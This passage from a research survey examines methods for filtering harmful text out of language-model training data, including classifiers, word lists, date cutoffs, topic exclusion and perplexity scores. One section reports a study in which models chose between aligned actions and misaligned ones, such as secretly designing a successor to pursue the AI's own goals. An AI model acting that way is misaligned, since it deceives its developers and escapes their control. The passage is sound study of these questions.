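| 0.05 | 22% | 4% | 17% | 41% |

When the researchers combined the strictest filter with two methods that control what the model writes, the figure for non-toxic prompts fell to 1%. To check the results, they had at least three people from a pool of 49 annotators rate each passage. Agreement between annotators was only 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, but their average toxicity ratings were broadly in line with Perspective's. The filtering had therefore reduced toxicity in the annotators' judgement too, so the improvement was not just a result of using the same classifier for both filtering and evaluation.

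Human annotators and Perspective disagreed much more on passages with high toxicity scores. Annotators rated far fewer of the passages scoring above 0.75 as toxic than expected from Perspective's scores. After the strongest interventions, most of these passages were false alarms, and many of them mentioned a social group. For the model trained with the strictest filter, 30.2% of passages that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

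Part of the increase in false alarms would occur even if the classifier's error rates stayed the same. Suppose it flags 80% of toxic passages and 2% of harmless ones. If 10% of a model's passages are toxic, about 82% of the flagged passages are toxic. If filtering reduces the toxic share to 1%, only about 29% of the flagged passages are toxic. As a model becomes less toxic, a larger part of its remaining toxicity score comes from the classifier's mistakes. Trying to reduce the score further may remove harmless text about gay people without making the model less toxic.

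Welbl and colleagues also found that human and automatic ratings differed when they used tweets as prompts. After the strictest filtering, the automatic test flagged at least one toxic passage for 22% of prompts in African American English and 14% of prompts in what they call White Aligned English. Annotators gave the passages average toxicity ratings of 0.02 for African American English and 0.04 for White Aligned English, on a scale of 0 to 1. The human ratings do not support the gap in the automatic test, although a small real difference could have gone unnoticed with only 100 passages for each dialect and model.

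The strictest filter also made the model worse at predicting text in general, roughly to the level of an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. The model's predictions worsened more on African American English than on White Aligned English, and more on text about female actors than on text about male actors. Perspective measures only toxicity, so the researchers had to test the models on separate collections of text to find this decline.

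The same dependence can be less obvious. In Anthropic's experiment on weapons knowledge, Claude models wrote the synthetic test documents, and the classifier that scored best on them was also a Claude model. IF-Guide, a method that selects training text by its effect on a model, uses the same toxicity classifier to select the text and to evaluate the result. A human check like that of Welbl and colleagues can expose errors that the filter and the automatic test share, though it still requires defining harm. They argue that human judgement must ultimately define the benefits of reducing toxicity.

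### Labelling models learn from unfiltered text

Large language models provide many of the labels for training filters. They learned to recognise harmful text partly from corpora that contained it, so filtering those corpora could make later models worse at labelling. Welbl and colleagues found some evidence of this when they trained toxicity classifiers on the internal representations of their language models. The classifier's F1 score was 0.78 with the model trained on C4 without additional filtering, and 0.73 with the one trained on the most strictly filtered data. The filtered model's loss, a measure of prediction error, also rose by 34% on the documents that Perspective scored as most toxic, compared with 7% on the least toxic. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues that also found that filtering toxic text reduced models' ability to classify toxicity.

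This is mainly a practical problem. A developer can keep an unfiltered model for labelling and release only the filtered one. The 0.05 drop in F1 is also modest for a filter that removed 78% of documents.

A labelling model trained on unfiltered web text may learn associations that have little to do with harm. Welbl and colleagues note that earlier researchers linked false alarms about identity terms to how often those terms appear in toxic text. If many comments containing the word "gay" are abusive, a model can learn to treat the word as a sign of abuse. A smaller classifier trained on the model's labels would learn the same mistake. Labels from people who had not seen the model's answers could reveal the mistake, but a test based on the model's own labels would not.

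### Why similarity requires a choice of features

A developer who groups similar documents to avoid labelling them, and then decides which groups to remove, still has to choose how to measure similarity. The physicist Satosi Watanabe showed with his "ugly duckling theorem" that if every possible property counts equally, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

A dataset might contain three documents: a racist pamphlet, a speech calling for racial violence and a bread recipe. In the theorem, a property is the set of documents that have it. Each document either has a property or lacks it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible properties.

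| Documents with the property | Shared by pamphlet and speech | Shared by pamphlet and recipe | Shared by speech and recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Pamphlet | No | No | No |
| Speech | No | No | No |
| Recipe | No | No | No |
| Pamphlet and speech | Yes | No | No |
| Pamphlet and recipe | No | Yes | No |
| Speech and recipe | No | No | Yes |
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Any two of the three documents share exactly two properties. The pamphlet and the speech may both promote racism, and the pamphlet and the recipe may both be printed on yellow paper, but these properties count equally. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) gives the general result that any two of n objects share 2^(n−2) properties, because each of the other n − 2 objects can either have a shared property or not. With ten documents, there are 1,024 possible properties, and every pair shares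 256.

The usual solution is to give some properties more weight than others. In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (2022), the philosopher Ben Blumson rejects several alternatives and argues that similarity depends on shared properties weighted by how natural or important they are. *Semantic Measures for the Comparison of Units of Language, Concepts or Instances* (2013) offers the related solution that people compare partial representations of things rather than the things themselves. A filter does something similar when it represents a document only by its word counts.

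These choices do not have to involve harm. Imafuku, for example, favours simplicity by giving more weight to properties that a short computer program can describe. The theorem shows only that a filter based on similarity needs some choice of features, and that this choice affects which documents it groups together. It does not prove that the filter needs a definition of harm, or that every choice of features is equally useful. Grouping documents by vocabulary may separate the pamphlet from the recipe very well, but someone has to look at the groups to find out.

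The same difficulty arises when a filter generalises from seed examples, because the examples have many properties in common. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, linked his theorem to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so we cannot tell from these observations alone which description will fit later emeralds. If all the seed examples are hateful posts from English-language forums, they fit "hate speech" and "English forum posts" equally well. Ordinary forum posts could help a classifier distinguish the two, but someone would have to know that those posts were harmless.

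### What seed examples can show

Many filters start with examples of harmful text and an unlabelled corpus. The corpus contains an unknown number of harmful documents, so a developer cannot simply treat all of it as harmless. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed that a developer can still train a classifier from such data, provided that the labelled examples are a random sample of everything harmful.

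Their method starts with an ordinary classifier trained to distinguish labelled documents from unlabelled ones. For a document x, this classifier estimates p(labelled | x), the probability that the document has a label. Since only harmful documents have labels, this equals the probability that x is harmful multiplied by the probability that a harmful document like x has a label. If labelling is random, the latter is the same for all harmful documents. Calling it c gives

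p(harmful | x) = p(labelled | x) / c.

Suppose annotators have labelled a random 20% of all harmful documents, so c = 0.2. In a group of 100 similar documents, 75 of which are harmful, about 15 will have labels, and a good classifier will give each document in the group a score of 0.15. Dividing by 0.2 gives 0.75, the correct probability that a document in the group is harmful. Since c is the same for every document, dividing by it does not change their order, so a developer who only wants to remove the highest-scoring 1% does not need to know c.

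To calculate actual probabilities, a developer has to estimate c. Elkan and Noto recommend averaging the classifier's scores over labelled documents that it did not see in training. In a simulation where c was 0.2, this gave an estimate of 0.1928. However, their justification assumes that anything that looks like a labelled example is certainly harmful. This is often untrue of text because a news report that quotes a racist speech may look much like the speech itself. If all the harmful documents were in groups like the one above, the average score would be 0.15. The formula would then give every document in these groups a 100% chance of being harmful, when the true figure is 75%.

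Seed examples often come from outside the corpus. In that case, Elkan and Noto explain, the developer cannot determine from the data how common harmful documents are. Suppose 2% of a corpus closely resembles a set of known extremist pamphlets. All of these documents could be extremist, or half of them could be histories that quote extremists at length. The seed examples and the unlabelled corpus would look the same in both cases. The developer can still rank documents, but cannot calculate the filter's precision without labelling some of them.

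Random selection is the hardest assumption to satisfy, because people tend to choose seed examples that are easy to find or recognise. Suppose a seed set includes 40% of harmful documents with explicit slurs but only 2% of those that express hatred in coded language. Among 100 documents with slurs, 30 are harmful and the rest quote or discuss the slurs. About 12 are in the seed set, so the classifier scores these documents at about 0.12. Among 100 documents with coded language, 90 are harmful but only about two are in the seed set, so the score is about 0.02. A filter threshold of 0.05 would remove all the documents with slurs, most of which are harmless, and keep all the documents with coded language, most of which are harmful.

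Some methods can handle biased examples, but they need other information or assumptions. According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, earlier approaches either estimate each harmful example's chance of being labelled or make overly restrictive assumptions about how the labelling works. The method proposed in the paper still relies on an assumption, though a more general one. For a web corpus, it would be difficult to estimate how likely someone was to notice a particular piece of coded hate speech, especially if nobody has yet noticed any.

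Elkan and Noto's test shows why some labels remain necessary. They used 2,453 records of proteins that belonged in a specialised database and 4,906 unlabelled records from a general one. Knowledge of the field suggested that about 10% of the unlabelled records also belonged in the specialised database. In earlier work, the researchers had found 348 such records by hand, or 7% of the unlabelled set. They did not use these labels to train the classifiers, but they needed them to measure how well their methods worked. A developer can test a filter in the same way by labelling a random sample of the documents it removes and another of those it keeps. A fairly small sample of the removed documents is enough to estimate the filter's precision, but estimating its recall requires a much larger sample of the documents it keeps, because few of them are likely to be harmful.

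## Filtering by source, date, topic and surface form

Developers can sort documents by recorded facts, such as the website, author or year, or by features that a program can count, so that nobody has to label documents or judge individual passages. Many of these rules still depend on a judgement of harm, because someone chose which websites, words or topics to exclude.

| Filter | Information needed | Example of a rule | Where a definition of harm can enter |
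|---|---|---|---|
| Source or licence | Origin or copyright status | Keep only public-domain books | Choice of sources |
| Website or word list | Web address or text | Remove pages from listed sites | The list |
| Author | Usernames and past posts | Remove people who often post abuse | Judgement of their posts |
| Date | Year of publication | Keep only text from before 1913 | Choice of year, if made for safety |
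| Topic | Subject label or keywords | Remove all text about AI | Choice of topic and keywords |
| Surface form | Text | Remove documents under 50 words | Choice of threshold, if tuned against harm |

### Chosen sources and licences

A developer can keep only text from a list of approved sources. Similarly, a licence rule selects text by copyright status. Common Corpus, from which Arnett and colleagues took their historical samples, contains only public-domain text, mainly books and periodicals. Most of it dates from the 18th and 19th centuries.

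Because copyright expires with age, selecting only public-domain text can amount to filtering by date. The training text for talkie, a language model released in 2026, stops at the end of 1930. Willison (2026) points out in *Introducing talkie* that this matches the current US copyright cutoff.

Copyright status is not directly related to harm. A rule that keeps only public-domain text would keep racist pamphlets whose copyright has expired, and a rule that also accepts open licences would keep open-access papers on dangerous viruses. Both rules also discard most of the web. Arnett and colleagues note that digitised historical text is much scarcer than web text, so losing harmless documents in later filtering is a bigger problem for a developer who starts with a public-domain corpus.

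### Lists of websites and words

Lists of blocked websites or words take very little effort to apply, but a developer who downloads one adopts its creator's view of what is harmful, often without examining it.

Fabrice Prigent maintains the UT1 website list, one of the sources for Reflection's filtering signals, at the University of Toulouse 1 Capitole. He judges which category each site belongs in, and the developer judges which categories to block. Arnett and colleagues consider such lists effective against pornography but not against other offensive text, which appears all over the web. For example, a hateful comment on a news site has the same domain as the article above it, so blocking the domain would remove both.

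The word list used to filter the C4 corpus came from Shutterstock, a company that sells stock photographs. Shutterstock had used the list to keep unsuitable words out of its search suggestions and recommendations, and published it on GitHub as the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words". In the accompanying notes, Shutterstock acknowledges that the choice of words is subjective. The Google researchers who built C4 removed every page that contained any of these words, so the list also affected the training data of the several large language models trained on C4.

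A word that makes a poor search suggestion may be harmless in a document. Arnett and colleagues found that the many uses of "bitch" in one collection of historical newspapers all referred to dogs or other animals. Filtering with word lists can also remove text by and about minorities.

Word lists also miss harmful text that contains no listed words. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) reports an experiment in which researchers prevented a chatbot from using any word on a list. A toxicity classifier flagged 10.0% of the chatbot's replies to Reddit conversations without a list, 9.1% with one list and 7.9% with another. The researchers applied the lists to the chatbot's output, not its training data, but the result shows that most of the toxicity the classifier flagged did not depend on the listed words.

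### Removing authors and forums

Some developers remove all posts by people who often write harmful ones. *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (Deng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) explains that this can catch implicit hostility as well as explicit abuse. A classifier might miss a sarcastic remark about immigrants, but the remark would still be removed if its author had posted enough obvious abuse.

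*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* compared filtering by author with filtering individual posts. The models had 400 million parameters and were trained from scratch on Reddit conversations. One filter removed all of an author's posts if a safety classifier flagged more than 12% of them. Another removed a reply if the classifier flagged either the reply or the conversation leading up to it. Each model then replied to Reddit conversations.

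| Filter | Training data kept | Replies flagged by a classifier | Replies flagged by a word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 15.9% | 4.3% |
| Authors | 30% | 11.1% | 1.8% |
| Individual posts | 70% | 5.8% | 1.1% |

The author filter removed more than twice as much data as the post filter but reduced flagged replies by less than half as much. The researchers suggest that many people who are usually inoffensive occasionally write something offensive. With a 12% threshold, the author filter keeps all 100 posts by someone with 11 flagged posts but removes all 100 by someone with 13, including the 87 that the classifier labeled safe.

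This comparison may understate the benefit of removing authors because it relied on a classifier and a word list, which could miss the implicit hostility the method is supposed to catch. The difference disappeared when the researchers trained both models further on cleaner conversations. The classifier then flagged 6.4% of replies from the model with author filtering and 6.8% from the one with post filtering.

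Filtering by author requires usernames, which many web pages lack, and some way to identify harmful authors. Here the definition of harm came from the safety classifier. A developer could instead remove all posts by users whom forum moderators have banned, but would then depend on the moderators' definition of harm.

Removing whole forums avoids the need to track individual authors. The developers of the chatbot DialoGPT left out Reddit forums they considered offensive. In the same set of tests, only 0.1% of DialoGPT's replies to Reddit conversations contained a listed word, but the classifier flagged about 20% of all the replies. When the researchers made DialoGPT write longer replies, the classifier flagged 10%.

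### Cutoff dates

Historical language models are trained only on text from before a chosen year. Most have nothing to do with safety. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces a collection of Polish text from before 1918, describes several that researchers built for forecasting. Without a cutoff, a model may seem to predict events when it is only repeating what was in its training data. TiMaGPT, for example, is a series of twelve small models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022. Other historical models have earlier cutoffs, including Ranke-4B, with versions from 1913 to 1946, and talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) calls a "vintage" language model.

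*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how to build such a model. The team collected English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of it from books in Harvard Library's collections, and trained the 7.24-billion-parameter TypewriterLM on it. After cleaning, the corpus contained 54 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what Reflection had after removing near-duplicates.

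A date rule removes some dangerous knowledge without anyone having to recognise it. Chemists discovered the first nerve agents in the 1930s, and physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, so genuine text from before 1913 cannot explain how to make nerve agents or nuclear weapons. It can still explain how to make dynamite, which dates from the 1860s. These are inferences from the history of science. Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM's knowledge of events but not of weapons.

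The same rule keeps text that contains the prejudices of the period. In the 13 historical collections that Arnett and colleagues labelled, generally less than 5% of texts scored above 0 on their toxicity scale for each of the four kinds of bias (racial, sexual, religious and against disabled people). Scores for violence were higher, partly because the labelling model was sensitive to any description of a violent event. The labelling probably missed some offensive language, because the researchers deliberately ignored slurs when they set the scoring standard. They did not score modern websites in the same way, so these figures can't be used to judge whether old books are more prejudiced.

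Luo and colleagues warn that TypewriterLM may produce text that modern readers find offensive, and they plan to add safeguards to future releases. A developer who filtered by date to keep out weapons knowledge would therefore still need another method to keep out hate speech.

A cutoff date also removes much of a model's general ability. The table shows results from Luo and colleagues on two multiple-choice tests. ARC-Easy contains school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most sensible continuation of a description. Guessing gives about 25% on both.

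| Model | Training text | Parameters | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% | 25.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| talkie | Before 1931 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | Up to 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 65.9% |

TypewriterLM scored lower than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model less than a quarter of its size. Some of the gap comes from unfamiliar language. When Luo and colleagues rewrote 2,048 HellaSwag questions in 19th-century prose, TypewriterLM scored 40.0% and GPT-2 XL 41.2%. The models also differ in size and in how much text they learned from, so the table does not isolate the effect of the date. The talkie model allows a better comparison because, according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, its developers also trained a modern model with the same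 architecture and amount of computation.

The dates themselves can be wrong. Luo and colleagues removed web addresses, library stamps and other modern additions to old books, but some later text remained. Their largest source gave each item one main date, which for a journal could be the year of its first issue. A chemistry journal founded in the 1880s could therefore pass the filter with articles from the 1950s. The researchers traced the model's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to this error.

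Luo and colleagues measured this leakage by asking the models about 1,744 historical events. The better of two versions of TypewriterLM trained to answer questions gave a fully correct answer for 6.2% of events before its cutoff and 0.1% of later ones (one event). This suggests that little leaked through, but the evidence is weak because the model also failed on most events that its training text probably covered. Larger models memorize more of their training text, so small leaks may matter more for them. Luo and colleagues also think that modern social values could leak into a historical model, which would be harder to detect than a date or a name.

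### Evo 2 and the viruses left out of its training

Filtering out a whole topic avoids having to separate its harmful parts from its harmless ones. The Arc Institute and its collaborators did this with DNA when they trained Evo 2, a model released in 2025. They trained it to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence, using trillions of letters from organisms across all the main branches of life. Researchers can use it to estimate the effects of mutations or to design new sequences.

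The developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals, plants and fungi) to make the model less useful for designing dangerous viruses. They kept the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. They chose which category to exclude out of concern about harm, but they only needed to know what each virus infects to sort the genomes, not whether it was dangerous.

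The excluded category only loosely matches what is dangerous. It covers plant viruses that cannot infect people, but not bacteria that cause disease. Still, leaving these viruses out clearly weakened the model's performance on them. In the developers' tests, Evo 2 predicted their genomes poorly, and its estimates of how mutations affect proteins from human viruses were close to random. It performed much better on proteins from the kinds of organisms in its training data.

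Further training on the excluded material can restore at least some of the missing ability in both DNA and text models. Topic filtering is easier for genomes than for web pages, because genetic databases usually record which organism a sequence comes from. For ordinary text, developers have to identify the topic with keywords or a classifier.

### Removing text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether text about AI affects how a language model behaves. Many stories and articles describe AI systems that deceive people or seek power. A model trained on them may learn to predict that an AI assistant will act this way, and then do so itself when told that it is one. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. For one of these models, they filtered most discussion of AI out of the training text.

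They used a word list with two rules:

- Remove a document if it contains a general AI term such as "LLM", the name of an AI company or safety organisation, or the name of a fictional machine such as HAL 9000.
- Remove a document if it mentions an intelligent entity, such as a robot, and also contains a word from another list, such as "kills", "dangerous" or "extinction".

The rules flagged 9.30% of the data for the main stage of training and 7.88% for the final stage. The researchers repeated some of the remaining documents to keep the corpus the same size.

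This filter was broad, but the researchers' idea of harmful text influenced its word list, the test documents and the amount of data removed. They labelled 529 documents by hand to test the list, and wanted it to catch all 230 that showed misaligned AI, or other non-human intelligences in conflict with people, while removing less than 10% of the training data. Most of the flagged documents mentioned an intelligent entity in negative terms. Because the researchers cared more about catching every target document than about precision, the filter also caught harmless text, including a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a course on professional networking.

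To test the models, the researchers used a language model to help write 4,174 scenarios based on articles and a textbook about AI safety. In each, an AI chooses between two actions. In one scenario, the AI can design its successor to follow the developers' goals or secretly design it to follow the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from the textbook |
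|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with added examples of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, with added examples of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering reduced misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. The unfiltered model chose the aligned action only slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing, and the filtered model chose it more often still. General ability hardly changed. Once every model had received the same training to follow instructions, the average score on seven tests was 49% without filtering and 48% with it.

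The cause is less certain than the size of the effect. The filter removed articles on science, software, biology and military affairs as well as stories about hostile machines, and Tice and colleagues replaced the removed text with repeats of other documents. Any of these changes could have affected the answers. Training a model after removing a similar amount of unrelated text would help separate their effects. The researchers also trained only one model for each condition, because each cost about $35,000.

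Adding examples of misaligned AI made the model worse on the scenarios from articles, which the examples were written to match, but had no effect on those from the textbook. This gives limited support to the researchers' explanation. Adding examples of well-behaved AI worked far better than filtering, even on the textbook scenarios, and combining the two methods was only slightly better still. These examples often showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, whereas the filtered model had seen few examples of an AI making such decisions. Maini and colleagues found a similar advantage when they rewrote unsafe pages instead of removing them.

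The filtered model also remained vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, all the models became misaligned in unrelated conversations.

### Length, punctuation and repetition

Surface rules come closest to avoiding a definition of harm, because they use only features that a program can count. DeepMind's well-known rules for its 2021 model Gopher removed documents with fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words, or with more than one hash sign or one ellipsis per ten words. Other rules removed documents that repeated too many of their own lines or phrases. Luo and colleagues discarded fragments with a high proportion of capital letters or symbols, which often result from errors in scanning old books.

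These rules remove menus, spam and garbled text, and leave mostly fluent prose, which can also be harmful. A carefully edited racist book would pass all of them, as would instructions written in complete sentences for making a nerve agent. A minimum length might remove many threats and insults in online comments, but only because it removes short comments of every kind.

The same rule can therefore lower the harmful share of one corpus and raise it in another. Suppose 2% of the documents in each of two corpora are harmful, and a minimum-length rule removes 20% of the harmless documents in both. If the first corpus contains forum posts and much of its harmful text consists of short insults, the rule might remove half of its harmful documents, and the harmful share would fall to about 1.3%. If most harmful documents in the second are long political pamphlets, the rule might remove only 5% of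 them, and the share would rise to about 2.4%.

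## Filtering by how predictable a text is

A language model can score a document by how well it predicts the document's words. This requires no labels, and unlike rules about length and punctuation, it takes into account what the document says. Developers already use such scores to find low-quality web pages, and some researchers have tried to use them to find harmful text. The score depends on the text the model was trained on, so the choice of that text can introduce a definition of harm.

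### Perplexity

A language model reads a text from left to right and assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood. For a text of t tokens, this is

PPL = exp(−[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)] / t).

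Suppose a model gives the four words of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had chosen each word from four equally likely ones. If the last word had a probability of 1/1,024 instead, the perplexity would be 16. One unexpected word can change the perplexity of a short text a lot, but it has less effect in a long one.

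Running a large model on a whole web crawl is expensive, so most of the filters below use n-gram models. These estimate the probability of a word from how often it followed the previous few words in their training text. A 5-gram model, for example, uses the previous four words. KenLM, a popular program for building such models, runs on ordinary processors. In *Rethinking KenLM*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) scored 211 million web documents with one n-gram model in 37 minutes, at an estimated cost of $1.42.

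The table lists five ways to filter with predictions. Only the first needs no harmful or unwanted text.

| Method | Text that someone has to choose | Documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model of clean text | Respected text, such as Wikipedia | Those the model predicts badly |
| Models of good and bad text | Good text and unwanted text | Those that resemble the bad text more than the good |
| Holdout loss | Harmful text | Those that a model of harmful text predicts much better than an ordinary model does |
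| Model of harmful text | Harmful text | Those the model predicts well |
| Trigger phrases | A few harmful sentences | Those that make the sentences more likely to follow |

### Rejecting text unlike Wikipedia

Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) popularised the first method in *CCNet*. They deleted duplicate paragraphs from Common Crawl, sorted the pages by language and measured each page's perplexity under a 5-gram model trained on Wikipedia in that language. They then split each language's pages into three equal parts by perplexity: the head (lowest), the middle and the tail (highest). To test whether perplexity reflects quality, they trained word embeddings (numerical representations of words) on each part. Accuracy on a set of analogy questions was 77.9% for embeddings from the English head and 62.0% for those from the tail.

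This method relies on a judgement of quality, because someone chose Wikipedia as the model of good text, but it has no definition of harm. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) examined whether it removes harmful text. They scored 5.8 million pages from a late 2020 crawl and divided them into thirds in the same way. They counted terms from a list taken from adult websites to find sexual content, and used another list of terms and two classifiers, HateSonar and DELIMIT, to find hate speech.

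Because the thirds are equal in size, the last column of the table can be calculated from the others by dividing the rate in the least predictable third by three times the overall rate. Removing a third of the pages at random would give 33%.

| Flagged for | All pages | Most predictable third | Least predictable third | Share of flagged pages in least predictable third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more sexual terms | 0.73% | 0.08% | 1.98% | 90% |
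| 3 or more sexual terms | 1.36% | 0.42% | 3.11% | 76% |
| 3 or more hate terms | 6.38% | 6.19% | 8.26% | 43% |
| Hate speech (HateSonar) | 4.02% | 3.47% | 5.09% | 42% |
| Hate speech (DELIMIT) | 5.24% | 5.77% | 5.66% | 36% |

Removing the least predictable third would therefore remove most of the pages with many sexual terms, but it would barely change the share of pages with hate speech, which would fall from 5.24% to about 5.03% by DELIMIT's count. The filter would also be very imprecise, since 98% of the pages it removed would contain fewer than ten sexual terms. The word lists and classifiers make mistakes, but all three measures of hate speech give a similar result.

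The difference probably comes from how the pages are written. Wenzek and colleagues found that documents with long lists of keywords get high perplexity, and adult sites often contain such lists. But some of the pages HateSonar flagged were debates about racial supremacy or racist conspiracy theories. Pages like these can use complete sentences and much the same vocabulary as a news article, so a model trained on Wikipedia may predict them quite well.

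### Dialect, poetry and rare subjects

A text can be hard to predict because of its vocabulary, grammar, spelling, subject or layout. Perplexity combines the effects of all of these in one number, so it can't show which of them made a text hard to predict. A poem with inverted word order, a forum about repairing old radios and a badly spelled threat may all get the same score.

Wenzek and colleagues noticed this problem themselves. The tail contained valid text whose vocabulary differed from Wikipedia's, including conversational blog comments and specialised forums full of jargon. They thought some of it could be useful and removed nothing on the basis of the score. However, according to Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexed by Quality*, the developers of ROOTS, the training corpus for the language model BLOOM, did filter by this kind of score.

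Dialect causes a similar problem. Speakers of African American English may leave out "is", as in "he running". This is rare in Wikipedia, so a model trained on Wikipedia gives it a low probability. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 filters on African American English, including a perplexity filter trained on Wikipedia. Most of the filters were more likely to keep White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans, especially when the text came from social media or song lyrics.

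Harmless unusual text is also likely to be more common than harmful text. Suppose 1% of pages contain hate speech, another 10% are harmless pages in dialect, verse or technical jargon, and a perplexity filter removes half of each group. The filter would then remove ten of these harmless pages for every hateful one.

Training the model on ordinary web text instead of Wikipedia would make dialect and jargon more predictable. But it would do the same for common insults and racist slogans, so the filter might miss more of the text it was supposed to remove.

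### Comparing models of good and bad text

Kim and colleagues argue that a model trained only on good text won't reliably give bad text a high perplexity. For example, an advertisement for an online casino may be written in polite, correct English. They therefore trained two 6-gram models, one on good text (600,000 samples of scientific papers and textbooks) and one on bad text (a million tweets and about 776,000 spam messages).

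The two models' perplexities are on different scales, so the researchers converted each to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below that model's average. They then combined them:

score = α × z(good) − (1 − α) × z(bad).

They set α to 0.7 and kept the documents with the lowest scores. For example, a casino advertisement and a physics lesson might both have a z-score of −0.5 under the good model. If the advertisement has a z-score of −2 under the bad model and the lesson has +1, the advertisement's combined score is 0.25 and the lesson's is −0.65. The bad model's scores therefore make the lesson more likely to be kept than the advertisement.

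Kim and colleagues tested the method by keeping the 30% of documents with the best scores and measuring what share of the documents rated as educational by another classifier were kept. Filtering by the combined score kept 81.9% of these documents, compared with 70.6% for the good model alone and 55.3% for a model trained on Wikipedia. Adding the second model raised the estimated cost of scoring the 211 million documents only from $1.42 to $2.50.

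These results do not show whether the method removes harmful text. When the researchers added hate speech and profanity to the bad model's training data, the filter kept fewer educational documents. They think this happened because the added text was so offensive that it differed too much from ordinary web pages. The added text may still have helped the filter find hate speech, but the test did not measure that. The researchers also did not train a language model on the filtered data, because of the cost.

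The method can also repeat the problem with informal language. The researchers used tweets as examples of bad text, which taught the filter to reject a conversational style. One of their examples of a successful removal is a harmless anecdote about a girl called Sydney who tells her father that he doesn't need to be there. Removing it may be reasonable for a corpus of textbooks, but a developer who only wants to remove harmful text would have no reason to do so.

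### Holdout loss

Holdout loss, which Anthropic tested on text about weapons, also compares two models, one ordinary and one specialised in harmful text. The loss L is the average negative log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of perplexity. A document x gets the score

s(x) = L(ordinary) − L(harmful) = log[PPL(ordinary) / PPL(harmful)].

A high score means that the specialised model predicts the document much better. In this example, the perplexities are invented:

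| Document | Perplexity, ordinary model | Perplexity, harmful-text model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's story | 8 | 9 | −0.12 |
| Chemistry paper | 40 | 35 | 0.13 |
| Instructions for a chemical weapon | 40 | 10 | 1.39 |

The chemistry paper and the weapon instructions are equally hard for the ordinary model to predict, so it cannot separate them. The harmful-text model alone would rank the children's story as slightly more suspicious than the instructions, because simple sentences are easy for any model to predict. Comparing the two models corrects for this and ranks the instructions as far more suspicious than the other texts.

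Bayes' theorem explains why the comparison works:

p(harmful | x) = p(harmful) × p(x | harmful) / p(x).

A perfect model of harmful text would give p(x | harmful), and a perfect model of the corpus would give p(x). Since p(harmful) is the same for every document, the documents with the highest ratio p(x | harmful) / p(x) would be the most likely to be harmful. Real models only approximate these probabilities. Averaging over tokens stops long documents from getting extreme scores, but the score then no longer corresponds exactly to this ratio.

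The comparison cannot correct for a poor choice of examples. If all the harmful examples are scientific papers, the specialised model will also become better at predicting harmless papers, which will then get higher scores. The evidence for holdout loss as a harm filter is also limited. Chen and colleagues found that it did worse than two classifiers, and they did not train a language model on data filtered this way.

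### A model trained only on harmful text

Jansen and colleagues used a model of harmful text without an ordinary model for comparison. To detect adult and harmful content in OSCAR, a multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl, they first tried classifiers trained on labelled tweets. These did well on other tweets but flagged about three quarters of a one-gigabyte sample of OSCAR. A classifier trained on adult web pages and harmless text from elsewhere still flagged 65%.

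The researchers then reversed the CCNet method. They trained a KenLM model on 23,702 English documents that OSCAR had labelled as adult, and flagged any document with a perplexity below a threshold. The F1 scores below are averaged across the two classes, harmful and harmless.

| Filter | Harmful training examples | F1 score on its own test set | Share of OSCAR sample flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT classifier | Tweets | 91% | 78.7% |
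| FastText classifier | Tweets | 89% | 74.8% |
| FastText classifier | Adult web pages | 91% | 65.4% |
| Perplexity below 13.51 | Adult web pages | 99% | 1.01% |

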